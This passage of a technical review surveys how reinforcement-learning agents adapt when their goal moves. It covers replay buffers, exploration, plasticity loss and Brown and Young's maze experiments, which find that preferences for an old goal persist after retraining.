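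Hennes and colleagues then added a third choice that always lost. The policy-gradient player's regret, meaning how much less total reward it earned than if it had always made the best single choice, grew in proportion to the number of rounds. The regret of Hedge, an older algorithm that does not multiply updates in this way, stayed constant.

The critic still predicts a reward that no longer comes, but on average this error does not help redirect the agent. Suppose the critic predicts 1, the agent receives 0 whatever it does, and the policy keeps a preference score for each action. The agent steps right about 99 times in a hundred, and each time the update lowers the score for "right" by 0.01 times the learning rate. It steps left about once in a hundred, and that update raises the score for "right" by 0.99 times the learning rate, so the two effects cancel out on average.

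*An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that uses this imbalance to help the agent escape. The method changes only the score of the action taken. In the same example, it lowers the score for "right" by the full learning rate in 99 steps out of 100, and the policy soon becomes less certain. The effect fades as the critic learns to predict correctly.

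Garg and colleagues tested their method on Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and swapped the left and right controls halfway through training. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the ordinary method never recovered, while theirs did. A bonus for keeping the policy random did not seem to help the ordinary method. On a second task, the methods differed less. The researchers changed the controls rather than the goal, and they left out PPO because its many interacting parts would have made the results harder to interpret.

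### Old rewards stay in memory

Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. After the goal moves, the buffer still contains steps recorded with the old reward, so the agent keeps training on them.

Suppose half of the corridor agent's stored steps from cell 9 to cell 10 come from before the move, so they show a reward of 1 and the end of the episode. The other half show no reward and leave the agent in cell 10, from which it can walk back. If the agent trains on this mixture until its estimate $q$ for stepping right in cell 9 settles, then

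$$q = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.81\,q$$

which gives $q = 0.84$. Half of the examples contradict the old goal, but the estimate has fallen by only 16 per cent. Even if the agent also learned the correct values for walking to cell 0, it would go left from cells 1 to 5 and still go right from cells 6 to 9.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in DreamerV2, a deep reinforcement-learning agent that learns a model of its environment. The test was the same kind that Wan and colleagues used, with two targets for a simulated arm. With a large replay buffer, the agent predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the target whose reward was now 1. With a small buffer, it predicted that reward correctly but forgot the reward at the other target.

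Clearing the buffer causes the same problem. Wan and colleagues emptied DreamerV2's buffer when the reward changed and refilled it with 50 episodes of random behaviour. The agent then learned the correct reward at the old target, but its predictions elsewhere became badly wrong. The test was severe because the agent could collect new experience only near the old target. An agent free to move around would replace some of what it lost. Clearing the buffer also requires someone to know when to do it, and it does not remove outdated values the agent has already learned. Such values can mislead an agent that has no buffer, as they did the Q-learning agent that shuttled between cells 8 and 9.

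Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues propose a more selective remedy. When a new record arrives and the buffer already holds enough records of similar states, their method deletes only the oldest of those. In a version of Mountain Car with two rewarded states, an agent with this buffer adapted while storing about 30,000 records. Agents with ordinary buffers failed to adapt, including one that stored all 4.5 million records. The method needs a measure of which states are similar. The agent learned this measure from random behaviour at the start of training, which the researchers acknowledge was possible because their environments were easy to explore.

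Another option is to train without a buffer. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to a goal, then updated its network after every step using only data from that step. They changed the range of goal positions, disabled a leg or made the floor slippery. The best versions adapted quickly, with success rates up to 90 per cent higher than before the additional training. However, the robot could observe the goal's position and received more reward as it got closer, so it did not have to find the new goal by chance. The same approach was less stable when a robot had to manipulate objects, and performance sometimes declined over time.

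Some training methods produce misleading examples even from new experience. An agent that receives its goal as an input can learn from failures by treating each run as a successful attempt to reach wherever it ended up. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) describes how, after the goal changes, runs that still end in the old room can count as successes for goals in that room, so training on them strengthens the behaviour that produced them. The paper proposes also penalizing any run that misses the goal the agent was asked to reach, which stops this self-reinforcement even before the agent has reached that goal once.

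### A network that starts exploring again

The goal-change experiment in *Chaos-based reinforcement learning with TD3*, by Matsuki, Sakemi and Aihara, combines a very short memory with an unusual source of exploration. TD3 is an actor-critic method that normally explores by adding random noise to the agent's actions. Matsuki and colleagues removed the noise and put a layer of 256 units with fixed, random connections inside the actor. The connections were strong enough to make the layer's activity chaotic, so tiny differences grew and the agent's actions varied without any random numbers. Training changed only the weights that connect this layer and the inputs directly to the actions.

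Matsuki and colleagues trained an agent that started near one of the corners of a 20-by-20 field and had 200 steps to reach a goal. It wandered less as it learned. After 20,000 steps of training, they moved the goal from (15, 10) to (5, 10) and trained the agent for another 30,000. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and tested each agent every 2,000 steps. On average, the agents took longer to reach the goal after the move, then improved again. One agent's paths show it wandering 5,000 steps after the move and later heading for the new goal.

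When Matsuki and colleagues replaced the chaotic layer with a list of random numbers, the agent still learned the first goal but failed to learn the second. Its weights on the direct inputs had become much larger than those on the random numbers, so the random numbers barely affected its actions. Extremely strong chaos also made the second goal hard to learn, although much longer retraining reduced this problem.

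This comparison does not show that chaos works better than ordinary exploration noise. TD3 normally adds noise after the network has chosen an action, so the network cannot learn to ignore it, and Matsuki and colleagues report no goal-change result for that version. They did train ordinary TD3 on the original goal, and when they left its exploration noise on in one test, the agent no longer took a straight path. Because the goal had not moved, that test shows only how continued exploration affects an agent that has already learned the route.

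Two features of the set-up made relearning easier. The agent's inputs included its distance from the goal, so its observations changed as soon as the goal moved, unlike those of the corridor agent, which observes only its own cell. The buffer also held only the last 64 steps, so a single failed episode of 200 steps removed every example of the old reward. We therefore can't tell whether the chaotic network would have relearned as well with a large buffer or without the distance input.

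### Performance can drop even if the goal stays put

Performance often falls at the start of further training even when the task has not changed, so a fall in reward after a goal moves does not necessarily show how strongly the agent holds on to the old goal. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, trained agents on recorded data from simulated robots, then let them continue learning by acting in the same environments. With one widely used actor-critic method, agents in two of the three environments fell to nearly random performance before recovering. Agents that started with better policies generally had larger drops in performance.

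Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to overestimated values. An agent trained on recorded data may assign a high value to an action the data never covered. Once it can act for itself, it tries that action and temporarily abandons a better one. Agents trained with more conservative methods largely avoided the drop but learned slowly.

Other recent studies also find that performance can drop when training restarts. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to value estimates that grow out of control. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), a simulated one-legged robot got much worse at first, but after a million steps it performed better than it had at the start. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that all 24 runs recovered within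 38,000 steps, with a median of 12,000. Some of the reward lost after a goal moves may therefore come from restarting training. A network can also become less able to learn, which is a separate problem. To identify persistence, we need to check whether the agent still goes to the old place.

Restarting exploration makes the agent more likely to find a goal that has moved, but it slows the agent down if the goal is still in the same place. If the corridor agent acts at random half the time, its chance of reaching cell 0 under the old policy rises from about 4 in 10 million to about 1 in 240. But if the goal has not moved, the same agent takes about ten steps to reach it instead of five.

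Wang and colleagues limit this problem by keeping a fixed copy of the original policy. Their agent switches between the copy and a policy that is still learning, and relies more on the learning policy as that policy's measured performance improves. The approach builds on an earlier method in which the agent follows the old policy at the start of each episode and explores only towards the end. The earlier method makes sense when the old policy is roughly right, but in the corridor the agent would go to cell 10, the farthest cell from the new goal, before it started exploring.

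*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) changes how readily an agent abandons its current behaviour. The agent chooses between behaviours that last for several steps. Earlier methods apply a fixed penalty when the agent drops a behaviour, to stop it from switching constantly. In this paper, the penalty depends on how much better the current behaviour appears to be than the best alternative, so it disappears once the alternative looks at least as good. Since the comparison uses the agent's own value estimates, outdated estimates can still delay the switch.

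They tested this in a game where the agent steers a ball past obstacles to a target, which they moved after 250 episodes. In the next ten episodes, their agents succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for agents with a fixed penalty.

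## Does a network trained on one goal get worse at learning another?

Training on the first goal can leave the corridor agent's network less able to learn from new data. Researchers call this ability plasticity and its decline loss of plasticity. The agent may then learn the new goal slowly, or not at all, even if it explores enough to reach cell 0 often and its outdated values have faded.

### Early experience can spoil later learning

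Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the term primacy bias for a tendency to fit early experience so closely that later learning suffers. They showed an extreme form of it by training a simulated four-legged robot to run with soft actor-critic (SAC), an actor-critic method with a replay buffer. They let the agent collect only 100 steps of experience, updated it 100,000 times on those steps, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

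An agent that behaves badly also collects poor data, so this might have been a failure of exploration. To check, Nikishin and colleagues trained an agent with nine updates per step instead of the usual one, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a newly initialized copy of the same agent, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. So the first agent had collected useful data but could not learn from it. In another task, an agent reached the goal in about 2 per cent of its attempts but still made no progress.

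*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* counters the effect of early training data by periodically giving the network's last few layers new random weights while keeping the replay buffer. For SAC, whose networks are small, the resets covered every layer. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised SAC's average score over the middle half of results from 501 to 656. The goals in these tasks never moved, so the experiments show that early data can impair learning, but not how often this happens when a goal changes.

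### Units that stop responding

Later researchers looked for the cause inside the network. Many of these networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Such a unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. While the output is 0, a small change to the incoming weights makes no difference to the network's output, so training does not change those weights.

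In the corridor, a unit that receives the cell number $x$ and outputs $\max(0, -1-x)$ is off in all eleven cells. If every hidden unit were like this, the network would give the same two action values in every cell. It could still learn to reach cell 0 by always stepping left, but it could not learn to reach cell 3 from both sides, because that requires different actions in different cells.

Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how common such units are. They gave each unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units a score,

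$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k|}$$

where $\mathbb{E}\,|h_i|$ is the average size of the unit's output over a sample of inputs. A unit is dormant if its score is no higher than a chosen threshold. If four units have average outputs of 2, 1.9, 0.1 and 0, the layer's average is 1, so half the units are dormant at a threshold of 0.1 and a quarter at a threshold of 0.

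In DQN agents playing Atari games, the share of dormant units rose steadily during training. Sokar and colleagues traced this mainly to changing targets. When they trained a network to classify images with fixed labels, the share fell, but when they repeatedly shuffled the labels, it jumped at each shuffle. In Q-learning, the targets change even when the goal is fixed, because each target includes the network's own estimate, which changes as it learns, and moving the goal changes the targets further.

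"The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also tested whether a network with many dormant units could learn something new. The network was trained to reproduce the outputs of a better agent, so it did not have to find the right answers by trial and error. The network's performance got worse, while a new network given the same training kept improving. The paper's remedy, ReDo, gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the units can learn again with little or no immediate effect on the agent's behavior.

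### Thousands of tasks, or only two

The most extensive demonstration is by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on 2,000 tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of photograph apart. The tasks did not get harder on average, but their earlier paper, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports that accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the last. A network with no hidden layers was about as accurate as the trained networks were by the end.

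They also used PPO to train a simulated ant-like robot to walk, changing the floor's friction every 2 million steps. The agent did well until the first change, then got worse with each further change. Even with constant friction, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. Most of its units became dormant and its weights kept growing. Its stable rank, the number of independent patterns needed to account for 99 per cent of a layer's activity, also fell. Ten units that always rise and fall together count as one pattern.

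Growing weights can slow learning because an update of a given size changes a large weight proportionally less. Adding 0.1 changes a weight of 0.5 by 20 per cent, but a weight of 10 by only 1 per cent. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes this as a reduction in the effective step size. Dohare and colleagues largely preserved the ant's ability to learn by penalizing large weights and continually replacing a few of the least-used units with new random ones.

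Moving a goal once may not cause the damage seen in these results. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks. In another experiment, they taught a network to classify images, adding five classes at a time, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The earlier training helped at first and reduced accuracy only after 40 classes. By 100 classes, accuracy was 5 per cent lower than with training from scratch.

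A network can get worse at learning even when it has only one task, as happened with the robot that Nikishin and colleagues overtrained on 100 steps. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three control tasks with varying amounts of noise and found that plasticity loss was greatest early in training. A single goal change could therefore come after much of the loss has occurred.

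### A learned feature can leave others unlearned

A network can also fail to learn a feature because it no longer makes the errors it would learn from. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way frequent features reduce the learning signal for rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates it with a network that separates two groups of points in a plane. When the groups were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimizer and several standard ways of reducing overfitting did not change this.

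In the corridor with a visible coin, the agent may first learn to step right regardless of where the coin is. Once it steps right almost every time, it makes few errors, so its updates become very small, including the part that would have taught it to use the coin's position. The network could still learn to follow the coin, but it has almost no errors to learn from. When the coin moves, errors return, but the agent starts retraining with a strong tendency to go right and little tendency to follow the coin. If the two goals share a feature, the old preference can also inhibit a new one.

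### What recent work has revised

Counting dormant units is less reliable than it first appeared. *Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) finds that in modern networks the size of a unit's output is often a poor indicator of its ability to learn, and proposes measuring gradients instead. A more direct test is to train a copy of the network on new random targets and see how well it fits them, as *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) does.

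The cause of plasticity loss is still disputed. *AltNet* (2025) calls it unknown, while *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) proposes two causal mechanisms, one of which is that gradients weaken over time. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that in PPO, the spread of the agent's random actions significantly affects how much plasticity it loses. Exploration and plasticity may therefore be harder to separate than they seem.

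*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, covers about fifty remedies and recommends starting with general techniques such as layer normalization, which keeps the signals within a layer on a steady scale. Such techniques often work as well as specialized methods. But combining remedies does not always help. Bordne and Biedenkapp found that resets with layer normalization did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise they tested.

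The damage may also depend on how suddenly the task changes. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, substantially reduced plasticity loss by blending each task into the next, for example by mixing in a growing share of examples from the new task. Their networks learned from labelled examples, so it is less clear how much a gradual change would help an agent that must explore to find rewards.

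In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) slowly increase the scale of the rewards during training. If the scale grows by 2 per cent every 100,000 steps, a reward collected a million steps later counts 22 per cent more. This gives recent rewards more influence and keeps gradients larger, which reduces dormancy. The method improved scores on simulated control tasks by 18.5 per cent, though Lee and colleagues describe reduced dormancy only as a possible contributor. In the corridor, the method would strengthen the reward at cell 0 once the agent had found it, but not the evidence that cell 10 is empty, because a reward of zero stays zero at any scale.

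### Learning slowly and keeping the old goal are different

An agent can be slow to learn a new goal even if it has forgotten the old one. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained the agent Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a repeating sequence of Atari games. Each time it returned to a game, it had forgotten how to play and usually learned more slowly than before. In one game, its weights changed only 20 per cent as much on the tenth visit as on the first, compared with 75 per cent for an agent that played only that game.

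They then replaced the ReLUs with units that pass on both a signal and its negative, so that one of the two is almost always active. This restored the agent's plasticity, so it learned each game at least as well as an agent starting from scratch, but it still forgot the games between visits.

Brown and Young's maze agents often learned to reach a second object quickly, but they still valued features of the first object that the second lacked. Brown and Young describe this as consistent with known plasticity effects, but they did not measure plasticity. A network can also keep an old preference because nothing in the new training removes it.

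| Experiment | Does earlier training impair new learning? | Does the network keep what it learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Nikishin and colleagues, 100 early steps | Yes | Not tested |
| Sokar and colleagues, imitating a better agent | Yes | Not tested |
| Dohare and colleagues, 2,000 image tasks | Yes | Not tested |
| Abbas and colleagues, ReLU | Yes, in most games | No sign of it |
| Abbas and colleagues, paired units | No | No sign of it |
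| Brown and Young, two objects | Often not | Partly |

Finding no sign that training on one goal makes a network worse at learning another doesn't rule it out, because performance doesn't always show what a network has learned. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that a network can perform badly on an old task while still retaining the knowledge, which brief training on a few old examples may bring back.

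Dormant units are also unlikely to store an old goal. Sokar and colleagues removed them during training without changing the agent's performance. If a poorly performing agent keeps walking to cell 10, its active units must be producing that behaviour.

Retained knowledge can look like lost plasticity. In their 2023 paper, Dohare and colleagues discuss an image-classification experiment in which researchers added new outputs to the network for each task. Learning appeared to get worse, but most of the decline disappeared when they removed the old outputs. The network could still learn, but the old outputs had been interfering.

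### What a reset erases and what the buffer teaches back

Resetting every layer erases the old policy and value estimates along with any damage to the network's ability to learn. Resetting only the last layers keeps the features that the earlier layers learned, some of which may reflect the old goal. Neither kind of reset erases the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues found that their agents recovered quickly after a reset because they could relearn from the buffer, and that also emptying the buffer badly hurt performance.

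After a goal moves, an agent can relearn the old goal from outdated rewards in its replay buffer. If half of the corridor agent's stored steps into cell 10 still show the old reward, even a completely reset network trained on them would learn to go right from cell 9, although it had never been trained on the old goal alone.

We can find out how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the first goal by comparing the agent with one that has new random weights and an empty buffer and trains only on the new goal, for the same number of steps. Suppose that 95 of 100 retrained corridor agents step right in cell 8. The old goal may not be the cause in all 95 cases. Agents that start in cell 5 and learn to reach cell 0 seldom visit cell 8, so what they do there may depend on their initial weights. If 50 of 100 fresh agents also step right in cell 8, the first goal accounts for only the difference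 of 45. A third group, with new weights and the old buffer, would show how much of that difference the stored rewards can produce by themselves.

This comparison is less informative about why the retrained agents learn slowly. A fresh agent has more plasticity, but it also has no old route to abandon, so it explores differently. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, developed a way to add plasticity without changing the agent's behaviour at first. They freeze the last layers, $h_\theta$, and add two identical copies of a new random network, one of which cancels out the other:

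$$h_\theta(x) + h_{\theta'_1}(x) - h_{\theta'_2}(x)$$

Only the first copy, $h_{\theta'_1}$, learns, so the output doesn't change until training resumes. The agent had stopped improving in the Atari games Phoenix and Assault. The method doubled its final score in Phoenix but made no difference in Assault, because there the agent had to discover the use of an action it had not needed before to progress further.

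In the corridor, an agent treated this way would still walk to cell 10 at first. If it then learned the new goal faster than an untreated agent, lost plasticity had been slowing learning. If only a full reset helped, the old values or the old route would be the more likely obstacle. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and trains a new, partly frozen network to imitate the old policy before learning continues. This restores plasticity but also copies the old behaviour, so an agent can have almost entirely new weights and still head for the old goal.

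## Once the agent reaches the new goal, is the old one gone?

An agent that earns the full reward again after a goal change may still prefer the old goal when both are available. Suppose the corridor's goal is a visible red diamond, placed at a random end in each episode. After training, the designer replaces the diamond with a red cross and retrains the agent until it walks straight to the cross from cell 5, for a return of 0.656. No diamond appears during retraining, so the agent earns this return whether or not it would still go to a diamond if it saw one.

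A conflict test puts both objects in the corridor, one at each end, and records which the agent reaches first from cell 5. The objects should swap ends in half the episodes, because otherwise an agent that always goes right would seem to prefer the object on the right. Brown and Young ran conflict tests on a large scale to find out how training on a second goal affects the first.

### Testing 276 pairs of objects

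The mazes were grids of 8 by 8 cells, and each cell was a wall with probability 0.2. The agents were trained with PPO and saw the whole maze from above. Both the agent and the object started in random places. The training objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring). The tests added green and two more shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond. Testing each agent on all 276 pairs of objects took 27,600 episodes.

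Brown and Young trained 298 agents. Twelve trained on one object only, and 96 trained on one object and then on another. The other 190 trained in mazes that, in at least one stage, also contained a distractor, a second object that gave no reward.

An agent may reach an object only because it lies on the route to somewhere else. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured how often this happens in their smaller maze by pairing the yellow line with an invisible object. Their agent stepped on the invisible object before reaching the line in about 20 per cent of episodes, so they counted reaching the line first in 80 per cent as a full preference for it. The rate of accidental visits will differ in other mazes, and in the corridor it is zero if the objects are at opposite ends. In a maze, therefore, a few visits to the old object are weak evidence that the agent still prefers it.

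To summarize each agent's choices, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which were developed for rating chess players. Each object gets one score, and the chance that the agent reaches object A rather than object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

The agent chooses A 64 per cent of the time when A leads by 100 points, and 91 per cent of the time when it leads by 400. Reaching neither object counts as a third option, with a score fixed at zero, so the agent usually fails to reach an object with a negative score.

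These are the scores that correctly predicted 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties, where the agent's choices differed by less than 10 percentage points. The predicted share of choices was off by about 9 percentage points on average.

### The old preference survives

Brown and Young then averaged the scores of all objects that had a given feature, such as being red or being a diamond. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross, ended up preferring crosses but also kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. An agent trained only on the red cross did not have strong preferences for blue objects or diamonds.

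The same pattern appeared across all the two-stage agents that trained without distractors. For example, Brown and Young measured the effect of a blue first goal by comparing agents whose training differed only in the first goal's colour. Features that had appeared only in the first goal scored much higher at the end than in matched agents that had never trained on them, whether or not the two goals shared another feature.

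When the goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. Order mattered in these cases, since a shape usually scored higher if it belonged to the first goal than if it belonged to the second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

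Most objects had negative scores, which means the agents were selective and generally did not pursue them. But agents trained on more features pursued more objects, as they would if each new goal added preferences without removing the earlier ones.

None of this is visible in the reward, which usually recovered quickly after the switch. An agent that seeks anything red needs little retraining to collect red crosses, and that retraining does little to stop it from seeking red diamonds. A smooth reward curve may therefore indicate that the agent has kept its old preference.

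### A model with ten weights

To explain these results, Brown and Young built a model called latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten, one for each of the four colours and six shapes, and simulates how training changes them. An object's features form a list $\phi$, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Its score is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w$$

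where $w$ is the list of ten weights and $S$ is the saliency matrix. The matrix determines how fast the agent learns to value each feature, and how much training on one feature affects another. The score measures preference, on a different scale from Elo, and is not an estimate of future reward.

If there is one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$. Training raises $p$, but the model also includes a bonus, of size $\tau$, for keeping the choice somewhat random. The gradient is

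$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\,p(1-p)\,S^{T}\phi$$

where $J$ is the quantity that training maximizes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the same one that makes a confident policy slow to change. The first factor reaches zero when $v = 1/\tau$, so training stops once the rewarded object reaches that target score. Starting from weights $w_0$, the result is

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi \rVert^2}\; S^{T}\phi$$

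This is a projection, meaning that training arrives at the weights closest to where it started among all those that would give the new goal its target score.

The formula is easy to follow by hand if the weights start at zero, the target score is 2, and $S$ is the identity matrix, so that features don't affect one another. In this example, the agent trains first on a red diamond and then on a red cross.

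| | Red | Diamond | Cross | Score of red diamond | Score of red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on the red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After retraining on the red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |

In the first stage, the red diamond needs a score of 2, so red and diamond get 1 point each. When retraining starts, the red cross already scores 1 because it is red. It needs one more point, which red and cross share equally. This brings the new goal to its target of 2, but it also raises the old goal's score from 2 to 2.5, because the old goal is red too. In a conflict test, the agent would choose the old goal with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.5})$, or about 62 per cent. This figure illustrates the model and was not measured in trained agents.

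The example reproduces the main findings. The preference for diamonds persists, the preference for red grows, and the preference for crosses is half what it would have been if the agent had trained on the red cross alone. Reversing the order gives cross a weight of 1 and diamond a weight of 0.5. If the agent instead trains on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the two goals share no features, so all four weights end at 1 in either order.

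Brown and Young point out that this resembles blocking, an effect psychologists know from animals. If an animal has learned that a light predicts food, and a tone then accompanies the light, it learns little about the tone. The light already predicts the food, so there is almost no prediction error to learn from. In the maze, red corresponds to the light and the cross to the tone.

### Why nothing lowers the old goal's score

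The gradient points only along $S^{T}\phi$, where $\phi$ describes the new goal. In the example, the second stage can change the weights for red and cross, but not the weight for diamond. The agent never meets a diamond in retraining, so it never makes a mistake that would reduce its preference for diamonds. More retraining would not help, because the gradient is zero once the new goal has reached its target.

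Early preferences might matter less in real agents that train for far longer, as Brown and Young suggest. Other research has found networks that start to generalize better long after they have fitted their training data.

Features do affect one another in trained networks, so Brown and Young estimated $S$ from the agents' choices. They also estimated the target score (1.43) and the starting weights (−0.37 each). Shapes generally had more influence than colours, and crosses had the most. Black, the colour of the walls, had less influence than the other training features. Training on crosses also slightly lowered the score of diamonds, so retraining can weaken an agent's preference for an old goal even if that goal never appears in retraining.

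Putting these estimates into the projection formula gives the predictions in the last column. Each row is a conflict test against the red cross.

| Training | Other object in the test | Chosen over the red cross, simple example | Chosen over the red cross, fitted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond, then red cross | Red diamond | 62% | 61% |
| Red cross only | Red diamond | 27% | 9% |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | Blue diamond | 50% | 43% |
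| Red cross only | Blue diamond | 12% | 4% |

We need the rows for agents trained only on the red cross as a comparison. In the simple example, an agent that has never trained on a diamond still chooses the red diamond 27 per cent of the time, because it is red. We should attribute only the remaining 35 percentage points of the 62 per cent to the first stage of training.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) provides independent evidence that, of the many policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on an agent's own current behaviour tends to find one close to the original. The paper compared reinforcement learning with supervised learning from examples as ways to train an existing model on a new task. The two did similarly well on the new task, but reinforcement learning preserved far more of the model's earlier abilities. How much the model forgot depended on how far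 its behaviour on the new task had moved from its original behaviour.

Shenfeld and colleagues worked with language models and robots. They measured distance by the probabilities of actions, whereas Brown and Young's projection measures it by weights. Shenfeld and colleagues also treat what the model keeps as a benefit, but keeping an old goal is a problem when the designer wanted to replace it.

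### Leaving the old goal in the maze

The designer can leave the old object in the maze during retraining and stop rewarding it, which makes it a distractor. The agent now has three possible outcomes: the new goal with probability $p_g$, the distractor with probability $p_d$, or neither. The probability of reaching the new goal changes with the weights as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p_g}{\partial w} = p_g\left[(1-p_g)\,S^{T}\phi_g - p_d\,S^{T}\phi_d\right]$$

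The first term raises the weights of the new goal's features, as before. The second lowers the weights of the distractor's features, and lowers them more the more often the agent chooses the distractor.

In the simple example, the agent starts retraining with a score of 2 for the red diamond and 1 for the red cross. It therefore chooses the diamond 67 per cent of the time, the cross 24 per cent and neither 9 per cent. Both objects are red, so the two terms nearly cancel for red, while the weight on diamond falls and the weight on cross rises. If the weights follow the gradient in small steps until it reaches zero, they end at 1.38 for red, −0.48 for diamond and 1.86 for cross. The old goal then scores 0.90 and the new one 3.24, so the agent would choose the old goal in only 9 per cent of conflict tests, compared with 62 per cent when the old goal was absent from retraining.

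As the agent goes to the diamond less often, $p_d$ shrinks and the correction weakens, so little pushes the diamond's score down further. The second term doesn't help an agent that explores too little to reach the new goal either, because the whole expression is multiplied by $p_g$.

These percentages also come from the model, but some evidence suggests that it handles distractors well. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained without distractors, it predicted the choices of agents trained with distractors about as well as it predicted choices in general. That supports the equation across many kinds of training, but a designer who relied on it to remove a particular goal would still need to run the conflict test.

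### How much does the first goal explain?

Brown and Young compared their model with simpler ones. One, the memoryless model, used only the last stage of training. Another used both stages but treated them as simultaneous. They measured each model's error by the KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of reaching one object, the other or neither match the observed frequencies, and grows as they differ more.

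| Model | Average error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Both stages, order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Memoryless | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal chance of each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

No model of this kind could get its error below 0.092, even with scores fitted separately to every agent and object. Compared with giving every object an equal chance, the full model achieves 79 per cent of the possible reduction in error, and the memoryless model achieves 59 per cent. The last goal therefore explains most of what can be predicted about an agent's choices, but knowing the earlier goal adds another 20 percentage points.

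The last column shows a harder test, in which models fitted to agents trained on one object were used to predict the preferences of agents trained on two. The full model still did much better than the memoryless one.

The model that ignores order makes predictions close to those of the full model. In the simple example, training on both goals at once would give each a score of 2, and the agent would choose each half the time. With training in sequence, the agent chooses the old goal 62 per cent of the time, so the two models differ by only 12 percentage points. When the goals share no feature, the predictions are the same. Order does have effects, but Brown and Young acknowledge that these account for a small part of the variation and that their model may not describe them fully.

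This result suggests that the first goal persists after retraining. If retraining had overwritten it, a model that treats both stages of training equally would have predicted the agent's choices badly. We can predict a retrained agent's choices much as if it had been trained on both objects from the start.

Brown and Young's averages are more reliable than their results for any single agent. They trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone can reverse an agent's preference. A particular agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross might therefore have turned out differently with another seed. Many of Brown and Young's comparisons partly make up for this by pooling dozens of agents with equivalent training.

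All 298 agents also used the same algorithm, the same network design and similar mazes. Shape outweighed colour, probably because of the kind of image-processing network the agents used. The model calculates an object's score by adding up the contributions of its features, which suits objects built from a colour and a shape but may not suit more complicated goals.

### When the goal is a place

Brown and Young changed which object gave the reward, but in the original corridor problem the reward moves to another place. Unlike an old object, which can be missing from retraining, cell 10 is always there. At first the retrained agent keeps walking into cell 10 and finding nothing, so the cell acts like a distractor. Once the agent has learned to go left from cell 5, however, it seldom enters cells 6 to 9, and the old preference can survive there for the same reason that the preference for diamonds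 does.

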